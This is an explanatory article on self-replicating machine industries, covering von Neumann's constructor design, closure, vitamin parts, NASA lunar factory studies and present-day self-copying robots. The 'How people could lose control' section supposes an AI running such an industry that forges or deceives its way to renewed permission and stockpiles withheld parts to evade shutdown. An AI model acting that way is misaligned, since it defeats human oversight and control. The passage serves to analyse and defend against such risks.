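# Self-replicating machine industry and the risk that it runs on outside human control

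## What is a self-replicating machine industry, and how could it escape control?

A self-replicating machine industry is a set of mines, refineries, power plants, factories and robots that could together build a copy of themselves from raw materials. None exists today. Every industrial plant now running depends at some point on people to plan, make decisions, carry out repairs or deliver supplies, and engineers have built only fragments of what a self-replicating industry would need. The subject draws attention because such an industry could grow by repeated doubling, as a population can, and because an industry that needs no human labour could in principle keep running with no human in charge.

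### What counts as self-replication

*Self-Reproducing Machines* (Taylor and Dorin, 2020) defines a self-reproducing machine as a machine or manufacturing plant that can collect and process raw materials and use them to make a copy of itself within a defined range of environments. The definition includes the environment because copying depends on the machine's surroundings as well as its structure. It extends easily to a self-replicating system, which is a set of machines that together can make a working copy of the whole set, even if no single machine can copy itself. People would have to build the first set, called the seed, by ordinary means.

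Self-replication is a matter of degree, because a system may supply only some of what it needs to copy itself. The share it supplies is called its closure, which can be measured by mass, by kinds of part, or by energy and information. A part that the system needs but cannot make, such as a computer chip, is called a vitamin part, after the nutrients that an animal has to eat because its body cannot make them.

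Most automation has nothing to do with replication. IBM once ran a keyboard factory in Texas in which no human hand touched the product, as Freitas and Merkle reported in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), a survey of the engineering. A few engineers and technicians looked after the machines, and drivers brought materials and took the keyboards away. The plant made keyboards and no keyboard plants, so its output stayed near the level its builders had planned. (Freitas and Merkle remark that it was arguably "partially self-replicating", because the factory's own computers had keyboards, which gives an idea of how far the term can stretch.)

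Self-repair also falls short of self-replication. A robot that swaps a worn gripper for a spare is still one robot, and it stops when the spares run out. The two abilities converge in the extreme case, since a system that could make and fit all its own parts from ore would need only some surplus capacity to build a second system.

Self-sufficiency is the ability to maintain, repair and expand without any human labour, physical or mental. A system can replicate without being self-sufficient. Freitas and Merkle accept a factory as self-replicating if it holds all the tools for its own manufacture, even if it needs human operators. One possible example they give is a $3.2 million assembly plant, designed for sale to developing countries, that was meant to produce more than 700 kinds of small factory, for products from nails to storage batteries. They found nothing in print on whether those small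 factories could together build a second assembly plant, but they thought it plausible. Even if the small factories could do so, growth would end if the workers stopped working, which is why self-sufficiency is the property that matters for control.

Self-replicating machine industry can also be confused with software that copies itself between computers. A computer worm can spread very quickly, but it copies only information and cannot build more computers. It relies on hardware that human industry has already built and supplied with power. In 2020 Taylor and Dorin found that programs that replicate and evolve already existed, while physical replicators for manufacturing were mostly still concepts and prototypes. The two are still connected, because software would run any automated industry, and Taylor and Dorin point to computer viruses designed to damage physical infrastructure.

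Some machines are harder to classify. An open-source RepRap 3D printer prints many of its own plastic parts, but its motors and electronics come from elsewhere and a person has to assemble the copy, so it has partial closure and no self-sufficiency.

An unlit factory, which runs without workers on the floor, may look much closer to a self-replicating industry, especially when it makes robots. The Japanese firm Fanuc opened such a plant in 1981, with a planned supervisory staff of 100, and ran it unattended for one or two shifts out of three. It lost money and closed. In a successor plant of 1998, a two-armed robot with a vision sensor and six force sensors assembled smaller robots. Freitas and Merkle call the robots there self-replicating in effect, "given parts". Gershenson and Čejková (2021), in *Artificial life*, wrote that factories in which robots construct robots have never existed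 outside fiction. That claim is too strong for assembly but holds for the whole process, because the Fanuc robots put together components that other firms and people had made, and they did not build the plant.

A bacterium passes the test because it takes in simple substances and energy and divides into two working cells without help. It too relies on its surroundings, and some species need nutrients that they cannot synthesise, so a system can replicate without full closure as long as its environment keeps supplying what it cannot make. A bacterium also has no plan or purpose in any ordinary sense, which suggests that a machine would not need intelligence to multiply out of control.

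A national economy uses its steelworks, machine shops and power stations to build more of them. If people count as components, a large economy is close to self-replicating apart from its imports, and the world economy has no imports. But either economy would fail without people. A self-replicating machine industry would be the industrial part of such an economy, with machines doing all the work that people do now.

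This is also why the replicating unit is more likely to be a network of factories than a single robot. A robot contains steel, magnets, lubricants, wiring and chips, and each of these needs its own equipment, some of which, such as a blast furnace or a chip plant, is too large for a robot to carry. A chip plant also makes far more chips than one copy of anything requires, so it is worth building only if it supplies many other factories. Machine tools are a small-scale example. One tool can make few of its own parts, but a shop with about a dozen different tools can make nearly all the parts of every tool in it, if people direct the cutting and do the assembly.

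In *Erewhon* (1872), the English writer Samuel Butler called a complicated machine "a city or society". No steam engine had ever made another, but special machines made each of its parts, so Butler concluded that steam engines had a reproductive system. An industry that reproduces this way may have no single switch, and its sites may lie in several countries, which would make it harder to stop. But goods have to move between the sites, and people can interrupt that traffic.

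### The idea from 1863 to 2026

Speculation about machines that reproduce goes back to the late 1600s. The fear that they might displace people came with the theory of evolution, and Taylor and Dorin's *Babbage Meets Darwin* places the first extended discussions in the twenty years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859. Butler, then a sheep farmer in New Zealand, opened the subject in June 1863 with a letter to a Christchurch newspaper, reprinted in his *Canterbury Pieces* (1914). He predicted that machines would one day hold supremacy over the world and, perhaps not quite seriously, called for all of them to be destroyed. But he also observed that machines still relied on people to fuel, repair and reproduce them, and would fare very badly if humanity died out. That is still true, and whether machines could keep going without people remains a good test of self-sufficiency.

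In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann gave the theory of self-replicating machines a rigorous basis by designing a machine that assembles a copy of itself from a stock of parts. Taylor and Dorin write in *From Idea to Reality* that his work also contains the first version of the self-replicator as a general-purpose manufacturing machine.

In Philip K. Dick's story "Autofac", published in November 1955, a network of automatic factories set up during a world war is still making food and consumer goods five years later, and the survivors have no way to reach its controls. The factories are using up the raw materials that people will need. A group of men wrecks a delivery, but the truck radios for an identical one. They then complain about the milk on a form, using a nonsense phrase ("thoroughly pizzled"). This brings out a talking machine to collect data, but it cannot process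 an argument for shutting down. Finally, the men provoke neighbouring factories into a war over scarce materials. In the ruins of one factory they find a hidden level that is still running and sending out metal seeds that grow into miniature factories. Freitas and Merkle count the story among the earliest in the genre to describe autonomous machine self-replication. The story is not evidence, but it illustrates a possibility that later writing often overlooks, which is that machines could escape human control without rebelling, simply by continuing to carry out instructions that people can no longer change.

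A year later the mathematician Edward F. Moore made the first known proposal for a practical use of self-replicating machines. His "artificial living plants", as Freitas and Merkle quote him, would stand on the seashore, draw energy from sunlight, extract materials from air, water and sand, and build copies of themselves. People would harvest them for a material such as magnesium. Moore granted that an automatic factory would be simpler, but a factory produces at a constant rate, while his plants would multiply. With a doubling time (the time a system takes to double its productive capacity) of one year, one plant would become about 1.07 billion in 30 years. He added that people could not let the plants reproduce indefinitely, because they would soon fill the oceans and the continents. He proposed building in a tendency to migrate, like lemmings, to places where people could collect them.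 This safeguard depended on every copy inheriting it intact.

Between 1973 and 1976, Japan's trade ministry supported a study of unmanned manufacturing. Its goals included self-reproduction, and it described a crew of 10 replacing about 750 workers. In 1980, a NASA summer study designed a self-replicating factory for the Moon, and in 1986 the engineer K. Eric Drexler warned of runaway molecular-scale replicators. In 2020, Taylor and Dorin thought a working physical self-replicator was unlikely in the near term but expected significant progress over several decades.

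Interest in the subject revived in 2025 and 2026, with AI and robotics considered together. Much of the earlier work assumed control software that nobody knew how to write. AI systems that can plan, design and trace faults make it less far-fetched that machines could take over an industry's mental labour, while robots take over the physical labour.

### How people could lose control

The central case is a thought experiment in which a company sets up a research division to find out how far a factory can run itself. The division has robots that build and repair robots, and software that buys power and materials, sells the products and pays the bills from a bank account. Then the company goes bankrupt, or loses track of the division in a merger, and the last staff leave. The account stays open, the software keeps placing orders, and the plant keeps producing and, where it can, expanding. The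 plant is now an abandoned system, meaning a working system whose owner has dissolved, forgotten it or stopped supervising it. Nobody has documented such an event, and the full version could not have happened yet, because no plant can maintain and extend itself without people.

Loss of control here means that no human both knows what the system is doing and can make it stop. For example, a former technician might know that a plant is still running but have no authority over it, while the electricity company could cut the plant's power but thinks it is an ordinary customer. Unless they talk to each other, nobody has control of the plant.

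An abandoned machine industry can end up running outside human control without any malfunction. The machines do what their builders intended, but nobody is left to tell them to stop. Better engineering does not help much, since a more reliable plant will run longer unattended. A more obedient AI system does not help much either, because nobody is giving it orders. The remedy has to keep a responsible human attached to the system or shut the system down when there is none. In the central case, the plant keeps running if it hears from nobody. An expiring permission would change that default, because the plant would stop unless a human regularly renewed its authority to run.

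A design fault can let machines escape control even when their owner is present and paying attention. A limit on the number of copies might fail, or a stop command might reach the original machines but not their offspring. A system spreads if its reproduction number, the average number of working copies it makes before it fails, is above one, and dies out if that number is below one. Most faults would simply break the machines, but a rare and dangerous one could disable a limit and leave the reproduction number above one. If copies also differ slightly and pass on their differences, any variant that escapes the limit will leave more descendants than those still bound by it. Taylor and Dorin note that people who work on manufacturing replicators usually regard evolution as a danger, because designers could lose control of machines that develop unexpected abilities. Registering owners and issuing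 permits doesn't protect against such faults, and an expiring permission also fails if the faulty part is the one that checks it. Engineers can reduce the risk by checking every copy against the original, testing that stop commands reach all copies, and withholding a vitamin part so that no copy can be finished without a delivery from outside.

Finally, the industry could escape control if the AI system running it could plan and had acquired a goal that its developers did not intend. If continued production served that goal, the system might try to get around the safeguards. It could forge the renewal of an expiring permission or deceive a human into granting it, and it could stockpile the vitamin part or find another supplier. That this could happen to a whole industry is a hypothesis, and its plausibility depends more on evidence about AI systems than on the history of factories. To guard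 against it, a safeguard has to work not only when nobody is paying attention or a component fails, but also while the system is searching for a way past it. This requires testing the AI system's aims before it runs anything, and keeping the means of stopping it, such as the power supply, in human hands and out of the software's reach.

These routes can also combine. If a plant is abandoned, nobody is there to notice faults in its copies, and an AI system with its own aims might benefit if its owner forgot about it.

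## What must a machine system contain to reproduce itself?

A machine system that copies itself needs machinery that can build, a description of what to build, and a way to give each copy that description. It also needs materials, parts and energy. In the late 1940s, von Neumann worked out how a machine could pass on its own description. The remaining requirements are engineering problems, for which engineers have so far produced only partial designs on paper.

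### Von Neumann's architecture

*Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath 1982), the report of NASA's 1980 summer study, collects several arguments that people have often made for why no machine could make a complete copy of itself. One is that a machine can only make things simpler than itself, in the way that an assembly line can make a car but no number of cars could make an assembly line. Another, which is harder to answer, is that a machine has to work from a description of itself to build a copy. If the description is part of the machine, a complete description has to include a description of itself, which has to include a further description, and so on for ever. A machine that inspected itself instead of reading a description would seem to fail too, because it could not inspect the part that did the inspecting.

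Von Neumann's design avoids this infinite regress by dividing the machine into a constructor, a copier and a controller, and giving it a description of only those three parts. The constructor, A, can build any machine X that the available parts allow by reading its description, φ(X). The copier, B, duplicates φ(X) without interpreting it. The controller, C, runs the constructor and the copier in the right order, puts the duplicated description into the new machine and switches that machine on.

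Without a copier, the system cannot pass on its full description. Given φ(A), the constructor builds another A, but the new one has no description and cannot build anything. Adding φ(A) to what is described does not solve this. Given φ(A + φ(A)), the constructor would build a machine that carries φ(A), but the parent carries the longer φ(A + φ(A)), so the offspring still has less than its parent. Extending the description further leaves the same problem.

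Von Neumann's machine carries φ(A + B + C), and it reproduces in three steps:

1. The constructor reads the description as instructions and builds a second A + B + C with an empty memory.
2. The copier duplicates the description as a string of symbols, whatever they mean.
3. The controller puts the duplicate into the empty memory and switches the new machine on.

The new machine consists of A + B + C and their description, φ(A + B + C), exactly like its parent. The parent used the description twice, once as instructions for building A + B + C and once as data to copy. The description does not have to describe itself, because the parent needs no further description to copy it.

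Cells reproduce in much the same way. A cell reads its DNA to make proteins and copies the DNA separately for its offspring. Von Neumann worked out the scheme before anyone knew the structure of DNA.

Later theorists found other ways round the regress. In 1970 J. W. Thatcher showed that a machine can hold a description of most of itself in fixed wiring and infer the rest from what the wiring does. In 1976 Richard Laing described a machine that needs no stored description. It builds a small inspector, which moves over its parent and identifies every component so that the parent can build a copy. Freitas and Gilbreath still recommended a stored description for real factories, mainly because the alternatives are more complicated. Another reason to prefer one is that it preserves the original design, whereas a machine that copied itself by inspection would copy its own wear and damage. Inspection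 is more useful for repair, because a machine can find faults by comparing its present state with its stored description.

A constructor builds whatever its description specifies, which need not be a copy of itself. Viruses exploit this by supplying a cell with their own DNA, and the cell then makes viruses until it bursts. In a factory that worked from a stored description, changing the description would change the machines it built, and the copier would pass the change on to their descendants. Anyone checking copies against the original would therefore have to check the description as well as the hardware.

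### The store of parts and the grid of cells

Von Neumann described two versions of the machine. One, the kinematic model, moves about in a store of loose parts. Its memory tape specifies which part to look for, and it picks up and tests parts one at a time, throwing back the wrong ones. When it finds two parts that belong together, it joins them, and it eventually assembles a duplicate with a blank tape. It then copies its own tape onto the blank one, and the last instruction switches the duplicate on. Von Neumann only ever described this model informally.

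Self-replication is more impressive the less finished the parts are. Freitas and Gilbreath imagine a row of robots, each complete except for a fuse. When a working robot plugs a fuse into its neighbour, it has in a sense reproduced, although nearly all the work of making the new robot was already done. At the other extreme would be a machine that could copy itself from a random mixture of atoms. Human beings, who depend on a highly ordered environment, fall between these extremes, as would any real factory. By 1959 Homer Jacobson, Harold Morowitz and L. S. Penrose had described simple physical devices that could copy themselves in specially prepared surroundings, and these are close to the fuse example.

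The kinematic model was hard to treat with mathematical rigour, so von Neumann took up a suggestion from Stanislaw Ulam and put the machine on an infinite grid of square cells. In this cellular automaton, each cell is in one of 29 states, and its state at the next time step depends only on its own current state and those of its four neighbours. One state is inert. Eight states carry ordinary signals, one for each of the four directions, at rest or excited. Another eight carry special signals, which turn inert cells into active ones or back again. Four states join and branch signals, and the last eight occur only briefly, while a cell is changing from inert to active.

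Von Neumann used these cells to design a machine with a control unit, a memory that can be as long as necessary, and a constructing arm. The arm is a path of active cells that grows into an inert region. The machine sets cells at the arm's tip, one after another, to the states listed in its memory. He showed that the machine can make any pattern of passive cells. The machine is itself such a pattern when switched off, so it can build a second machine, copy the description from its own memory into the new machine, and switch the new machine on.

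Freitas and Gilbreath cite an estimate that such a machine would need at least 100,000 cells and a program of about a million bits. The first complete implementation came only in 1995, when Renato Nobili and Umberto Pesavento used an extended version with 32 states. Their machine's body had 6,329 cells, and its description filled another 145,315, about 23 times as many. One replication took 63 billion ticks.

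*Mechanical Self-replication* (Lano, 2024) took the scheme back towards physical machinery by simulating six types of small machine made from five types of block. The Stick-Maker and the Copier duplicate a tape on which raised bumps encode the instructions, so together they act as von Neumann's copier. The Sorter, Recycler, Decoder and Builder act as the constructor. They identify incoming blocks, match them to the tape, put them in order and glue them together. The simulation has no gravity, viscosity or rotation, the supply of blocks is essentially unlimited, and glued blocks never come apart.

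Von Neumann's kinematic and cellular models don't explain where the energy and materials would come from, or what happens when things wear out. In the kinematic model, the parts arrive free and finished, so someone else must have mined the ore, refined the metal and machined the components. The cellular model contains no matter. Moving an object means erasing it in one place and re-creating it in another, and all cells change at the same instant without using energy. The cells also never wear out. If they did, the design would be vulnerable, because it is extremely sensitive to errors in its signals. A machine in the grid cannot read the state of an arbitrary cell it encounters, which severely limits its ability to repair itself or other machines. Von Neumann planned a probabilistic model that might have dealt with unreliable components, but he died without completing any work on it.

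Von Neumann proved that self-replication is logically possible. A physical system would still have to gather its own materials, power itself and replace its machines at least as fast as they wore out.

### From parts to raw materials

The NASA team proposed a four-phase programme that shows how much work a machine avoids when it is supplied with finished parts. In Phase A, a robot arm assembles a duplicate of itself from supplied parts, copies its program into the duplicate and switches it on. The duplicate then has to build another robot, which the team called the Fertility Test. In Phase B, the robot also assembles other useful products. In Phase C, it receives only stock such as metal bars, ingots and sheets, so it needs machines that can make both its parts and their own. In Phase D, it receives only soil and ore, so it also has to produce every metal, alloy and process chemical. The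 team expected Phase C to be much harder than the earlier assembly work, and Phase D to be the hardest. *Self-replicating systems*, by the NASA engineers von Tiesenhausen and Darbro (1980), sets out a 20-year development and demonstration programme.

Closure measures how close a design is to reproducing itself without outside help. Freitas and Gilbreath distinguish closure of matter, energy and information. A system with matter closure can obtain and shape all the material in its own structure. This includes parts closure, which means the system can make every one of its own parts. A system with energy closure has enough power, in the right form, to run the whole process. A system with information closure directs all the work itself.

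Freitas and Zachary (1981), who developed the NASA team's work on the subject, point out that a system that is fully closed in this sense still takes in materials, energy and information from outside, but collects and manages them without human help.

A design can have one kind of closure without the others. Freitas and Merkle mention a lunar solar-cell factory, proposed in 1998, that would have had only energy closure. The NASA team considered a lunar factory that made all its own hardware while operators on Earth controlled it directly. Such a factory would have matter closure but not information closure, and it would stop growing when the operators stopped controlling it.

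On Earth, a machine system can make up for gaps in matter closure by buying the parts it can't make. An abandoned factory with a working bank account could order chips and bearings as its owners did, for as long as suppliers delivered them. It would still need something to work out what to order, notice when the wrong part arrived, and install the right one. For such a factory, information closure is likely to matter more than being able to make its own steel.

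Whether a design can reach parts closure depends on how fast its list of parts grows. Engineers would start with a set of machines, find the parts those machines could not make, and add machines to make them, but the added machines would have parts of their own. According to Freitas and Zachary, this process ends only if the machinery to make each part adds, on average, fewer than one new part to the list. If that average is k, an initial list of N parts grows to N + kN + k²N + …, which equals N/(1 − k). The final list is twice as long as the original when k is 0.5 and ten times as long when k is 0.9. If k is one or more, no finite factory can make all its own parts.

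The world economy reproduces its own machines, which shows that a finite list of components is enough, at least with people supervising. But the world economy is very large, and in 1981 Freitas and Zachary wrote that the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy was unknown.

To reproduce itself, a factory must be able to make every kind of part it contains. It must also make enough of each part and make it in time, which Freitas and Zachary call quantitative and throughput closure. A workshop that needed 30 years to make every part of a second workshop, but wore out after 20, would have perfect parts closure but could not reproduce itself.

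### Why the last few per cent are the hardest

Several studies from 1979 and 1980 concluded that a space factory that made particular products and did not replicate could reach 90 to 96 per cent closure of matter. The remaining 4 to 10 per cent would be vitamin parts. Freitas and Gilbreath give microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments as examples. These weigh little, so it would be cheaper to bring them from Earth than to build the equipment to make them.

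Part of the difficulty is chemical. Freitas and Zachary calculated how much lunar soil a factory would have to process to get enough of each element. For an element n, they define an extraction ratio

Rₙ = Oₙ / (Eₙ × Iₙ)

where Oₙ is the element's share of the finished machinery, Iₙ is its share of the soil, and Eₙ is the fraction that refining recovers, which they set at 0.93 for every element. If an element makes up 1 per cent of the machinery but only 0.1 per cent of the soil, its ratio is about 11, so the factory has to process 11 kilograms of soil for every kilogram of machinery. The same soil can yield the other elements in turn. The ratio for the whole factory is therefore that of whichever element is hardest to get in the amount required.

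They applied this to three lists of materials. Machinery made from 84 elements, in proportions based on American industrial consumption in the 1970s, had a ratio of 2,984 for full closure. A list of 28 elements, based on consumption in 1968, had a ratio of 1,631. The lunar factory in the NASA study used 18 elements and had a ratio of 45. All three passed 90 per cent closure at ratios between 2 and 14, so the first 90 per cent for 100 tonnes of machinery would take no more than about 1,400 tonnes of soil. Full closure would take 4,500 tonnes for the NASA design and almost 300,000 tonnes for the 84-element list. Freitas and Zachary concluded that it might be cheaper to import the last 5 to 10 per cent, and that a system without imports should use common elements wherever possible.

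These figures cover elements, but a factory with all the silicon it needs can still be unable to make a chip. Chip-making also requires very pure materials, very clean rooms, and lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon. *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016) points out that this equipment is heavy and that copying it would take up much of a young industry's capacity.

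The main problem in reproducing bearings and precision tools is accuracy. A worn lathe tends to make parts less accurate than its own, and a lathe built from those parts is even less accurate. Toolmakers prevent this by measuring, grinding and correcting, and a self-replicating system would have to do the same in every generation. The old objection that machines can only make inferior machines is logically wrong, but it fairly describes what happens in a badly run workshop.

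A closure figure therefore means little without a unit. Freitas and Merkle report that in 1995 Raj Reddy, the head of the Robotics Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, listed "95% self-replicating systems" among the goals that would come within technological reach in twenty years. If the 95 per cent is measured by mass, such a system could still lack essential parts. In the first set of equipment that Metzger and colleagues would send to the Moon, electronics make up about 390 kilograms of 7.7 tonnes, or 5 per cent, excluding any in the power station. A system that made everything except those electronics would be 95 per cent closed by mass but unable to complete a robot.

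### The NASA lunar factory

One of the NASA team's two designs is a fixed factory that builds complete copies of itself on neighbouring sites. It has a plant for processing materials, a plant for making parts, a production facility for useful goods, and a "universal constructor" that assembles new factories with the help of mobile units. Each factory builds three copies and then turns to production, so one factory becomes 40 after three generations. The constructor controls each copy until it has handed over the control functions, with an override for people outside. The design might need gigawatts of power. The team ruled out a nuclear plant as too massive and too difficult to replicate, and instead assumed a solar power station covering tens of square kilometres.

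The other design grows outwards from a 100-tonne seed that covers a disc 120 metres across. Mining robots dig lunar soil from a ring-shaped pit around the factory. The chemical sector separates the minerals and extracts the elements, mostly with hydrofluoric acid. The fabrication sector casts parts from iron, aluminium, magnesium and basalt (a volcanic rock), and lasers finish the ones that need close tolerances. Robots assemble the parts into machines, and other robots carry these to the edge of the disc or use them for repairs. Paving robots melt the soil with focused sunlight to make a floor of basalt slabs, and a canopy of solar cells spreads over the floor as the factory grows. A central computer, partly buried to protect it from radiation, runs the site.

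| Part of the seed | Estimated mass (tonnes) |
|---|---|
| Navigation and communication beacons | 1 |
| Paving robots | 12 |
| Mining robots | 4.4 |
| Chemical processing | 15.3–76.4 |
| Parts fabrication | 0.1–20.4 |
| Assembly robots | 0.1–1.2 |
| Warehouse and transport vehicles | 2 |
| Mobile assembly and repair robots | 4 |
| Central computer | 2.2 |
| Solar canopy | 22 |
| Total | 63.1–145.6 |

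The total range includes 100 tonnes, but the team had picked that figure as a trial value. It was roughly what four Apollo missions could have landed, and it lay between an earlier estimate of 15 to 107 tonnes for partially self-replicating lunar factories and another of 433 tonnes for the seed of an interstellar mission. NASA's former administrator had also used it in public statements. The one engineering reason was that some equipment could not shrink much further. An acid-leaching plant, for example, has a minimum mass of about a tonne, and the design needs two.

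The replication time of one year was also a working assumption. The team supposed that the seed would make 100 tonnes of its own components in a working year, then estimated the equipment and power this would take. Such a calculation can show that one year is not absurd, but not that the factory would achieve it. The seed would also need a year after landing to unpack and set itself up before it copied anything.

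The power estimates range from 0.47 to 11.5 megawatts, with a nominal value of 1.7. The team also estimated that a description of the seed would fill about 272 billion bits, or 34 gigabytes. That now fits on a cheap memory card, but someone would still have to write the description, including designs for every part and procedures for every fault.

The estimate is weakest on electronics. The team lists 3 tonnes for electronics production, in brackets, but its low estimate for the whole fabrication sector is 137 kilograms. The low total for the seed therefore leaves out the plant that would make the parts that are hardest to produce.

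Freitas and Merkle note that the study aimed for full closure of materials, but it never measured how close the design came. The figure of 90 to 96 per cent comes from earlier studies of factories that did not replicate. The closest thing to an estimate for this factory is Freitas and Zachary's calculation for 18 elements, which covers chemistry but not manufacture. To prove parts closure, someone would have to list every screw, washer and spring in the seed and show that the factory could make enough of each. The team argued that parts closure was plausible but did not draw up the list. Freitas and Gilbreath call the numbers crude estimates and the design a proof of principle, which seems about right. The design shows that each job has a known or foreseeable method and that the total mass is one a space agency could consider. Nobody has built the factory or tested whether its parts would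 work together.

### Later designs, and what engineers have tested

Later designers tried to make the seed smaller or its raw materials simpler. Freitas and Merkle describe a lunar design, completed in 2004, in which the first shipment would weigh only 5 to 10 tonnes and consist of two robots, a small furnace, moulds, mirrors and solar panels. People on Earth would use these to build the full factory by remote control, and it would eventually occupy about a square kilometre. In exchange for the lower mass, the design gives up information closure during construction, when the factory could do nothing without its operators.

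In "Exponential Growth of Large Self-Reproducing Machine Systems" (1995), Klaus Lackner and Christopher Wendt proposed a colony of small, specialised machines, called auxons, that would run in a desert on sunlight, ordinary dirt and air. Like the NASA team, they started with the elements abundant in the ground and looked for machines that could be made from them. A desert has some advantages over the Moon, since nothing has to be launched, repair crews can drive to the site, and a lorry can bring whatever the colony cannot make. But desert wind and dust are hard on mirrors and moving parts. Lackner and Wendt did not build a colony to test the design.

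Metzger and colleagues start with a system that cannot replicate itself, then improve it over six generations. The first shipment to the Moon consists of excavators, chemical plants, a metal refinery, a machine that makes solar cells, eight 3D printers, three humanoid robots and a power station. These machines can only make crude alloys, so the second generation is 2.5 times as heavy as the first for the same work. Later generations improve their materials and make more of their electronics on the Moon, with targets of 90 per cent in the third generation, 95 in the fourth, 99 in the fifth and 100 in the sixth. The lithography machines that make the first lunar chips would themselves run on chips from Earth. If the Moon never made chips, imports would have to grow along with the industry, so the plan eventually requires the industry to make everything it needs. Metzger and colleagues avoid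 calling this industry a "self-replicator" because it would be a network of specialised sites.

In the more modest of two main cases, the plan by Metzger and colleagues lands 12 tonnes on the Moon over about 20 years and ends with 156 tonnes of equipment and 60 humanoid robots. In the faster case, it lands 41 tonnes and ends with as much as 40,000 tonnes and 100,000 robots. The main difference is that the slower case pauses production within each generation, which halves the average manufacturing rate. The final mass differs by a factor of more than 250. Because the results are so sensitive to one setting, they are best read as showing which settings matter. Metzger and colleagues also say the details matter less than the general picture.

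The numbers come from a spreadsheet that balances mass, energy and production time. Some of its inputs are based on tested hardware. Without electronics, the excavators in the first shipment weigh a total of 0.35 tonnes, compared with 4.4 tonnes for the mining robots in the NASA design, and the lower figure draws on field-tested prototypes. Members of the team and their collaborators had also tested small oxygen-extraction plants on the volcanic soil of Mauna Kea in Hawaii in 2008 and 2010. By then NASA had field-tested only basic oxygen production, so the plants for plastics, rubber and most other chemicals were extrapolations.

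The main cases assume that each 3D printer can produce half a kilogram an hour, but commercial machines of the time managed 0.10 to 0.15 kilograms. At that speed, a generation could take as long as ten years to build the next. Slow printing would be a problem even if the printers could make every part. Metzger and colleagues suggest using the printers to make moulds and then casting the parts, which should be much faster.

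To account for wear, the spreadsheet retires most equipment at the end of each generation, which is every two years in the main cases, and assumes that nothing older contributes to production. This is cautious for machines that would last longer, but it does not estimate how long machines would survive in lunar dust. The model also does not explicitly include damage to solar cells from radiation and small meteorites, although the industry makes far more cells than it needs.

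Metzger and colleagues also assumed that the robots would gradually take over from people on Earth, who would at first operate them through a delay of about 2.5 seconds. By the end, the robots would need what the roboticist Hans Moravec calls mouse-level intelligence, the ability to improve at a task through simple positive and negative feedback. The assumption relied on Moravec's forecast that robots would reach this level by 2030. If the forecast were wrong, the factories could still spread across the Moon, but they would need a growing workforce of operators on Earth and would stop without it.

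Alex Ellery, an engineer at Carleton University in Canada, has concentrated on motors and electronics, which most other designs import at first. Almost every machine in a factory contains a motor, which is made of magnetic, conducting and insulating materials that must be precisely assembled. Ellery proposes to 3D-print motors from materials that lunar soil can supply. For control, he would replace chips with vacuum tubes, which the earliest electronic computers used as switches. Tubes need fewer materials and much less exacting manufacture than chips, and the Moon already has the vacuum they require. They are also much bigger and slower, so a factory that used them would save a few kilograms of imports but need much more mass and power. His group has printed motor parts on Earth from ordinary materials, which is evidence that a printer can make the shapes, but making the magnets, wire and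 insulation from lunar soil has yet to be demonstrated.

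## How close are today's robots and factories to running without people?

No factory yet runs indefinitely without people, and no robot has built another from raw materials. A few machines have assembled copies of themselves from modules that people made, and some production lines run unattended for a shift or longer. People still make the difficult parts, clear jams, repair breakdowns and decide what to produce. Informed observers disagree sharply about how soon machines could take over that work.

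### Machines that have copied themselves

In the 1950s the geneticist L. S. Penrose and his son Roger made a set of plywood blocks that could copy an arrangement. The blocks came in two shapes, A and B, with hooks along their edges. When the Penroses shook separate blocks from side to side on a track, the blocks bumped together without joining. But if they first added an A and a B hooked together, with the A on the left, that pair's tilt tipped the neighbouring blocks until they hooked together the same way. A pair with the B on the left produced more pairs like itself, so the blocks passed on one bit of information. The Penroses supplied the finished blocks, the first pair and the shaking.

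In 2005 Hod Lipson's group at Cornell University showed a robot that built a copy of itself in about two and a half minutes. The robot was a stack of four identical cubes, each 10 centimetres across. A diagonal cut divided each cube into two halves that could swivel against each other, and electromagnets in the faces gripped or released neighbouring cubes. The stack bent over, picked up a loose cube, set it down and went back for the next, and the half-finished copy bent to help with its own construction. But every cube already contained a motor, a processor and the program, and the researchers put fresh cubes at fixed pick-up points and supplied power through the table. Even the first phase of NASA's 1980 programme required more, because its robot had to load the program into its duplicate.

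Unlike the Cornell robot, the RepRap 3D printer makes parts but doesn't assemble them. In 2008 Adrian Bowyer's team at the University of Bath used one to print a set of parts for a second printer, which then started printing parts for a third. The printed parts made up about half of the machine's components, not counting nuts and bolts. People supplied the other parts and put the machine together. A machine with the abilities of both the printer and the Cornell robot still couldn't make its own motors and chips.

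Lipson later moved to Columbia University, where in 2025 his group published work on what it calls robot metabolism. The basic unit is a motorised bar that can lengthen and shorten, with a magnetic connector at each end. Separate bars crawled together and joined into flat shapes, some of which folded up into a tetrahedron that could move around. One tetrahedron picked up an extra bar and used it as a walking stick, which let it move downhill about two-thirds faster. The robots could also drop a dead bar and replace it. A self-replicating system would also need to grow and repair itself, but these robots did so using finished bars from the laboratory.

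Robots also have to learn their jobs, and so far people have done most of the teaching. In *Import AI 463*, Clark describes ENPIRE, a system in which NVIDIA researchers handed much of this work to coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run software. Each station has two fixed robot arms, cameras and a computer. An agent works out a way to control the arms, the arms try it, and the station scores the attempt and puts the objects back. The agent then reads the logs, consults the research literature and revises its code. The agents reached a 99 per cent success rate on tasks such as pushing a T-shaped block into position, sorting pins into a box and cutting a zip tie. Groups of eight agents found good solutions sooner than smaller groups, although the arms stood idle while the agents read and wrote.

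This method works only where a machine can judge the result and undo it. Clark points out that both used to take a lot of human effort, and more complicated tasks would probably still require it. A cut zip tie is easy to replace, but a robot practising furnace repair would need a way to break the furnace again after each successful repair.

A success rate that is good enough for a demonstration can also be too low for a factory. A machine that did one task every minute with a 99 per cent success rate would fail about 14 times a day, and somebody would have to fix each failure. If a product took 100 steps, each with the same success rate and no chance of correction, only about 37 per cent of attempts would succeed.

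### What people still do in automated plants

The term "dark factory", often used for an unlit factory, is slightly misleading because it leaves out the people who keep the line going. In 2012, John Markoff of the *New York Times* reported that 128 robot arms did the assembly at a Philips shaver factory in the Netherlands, but several dozen people still worked each shift.

Chip plants are among the most automated factories in the world. Vehicles on overhead rails carry sealed boxes of silicon wafers from one machine to the next, and people rarely touch a wafer. But engineers still install and adjust the machines, replace worn parts and investigate when the share of working chips falls. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, still employs tens of thousands of people.

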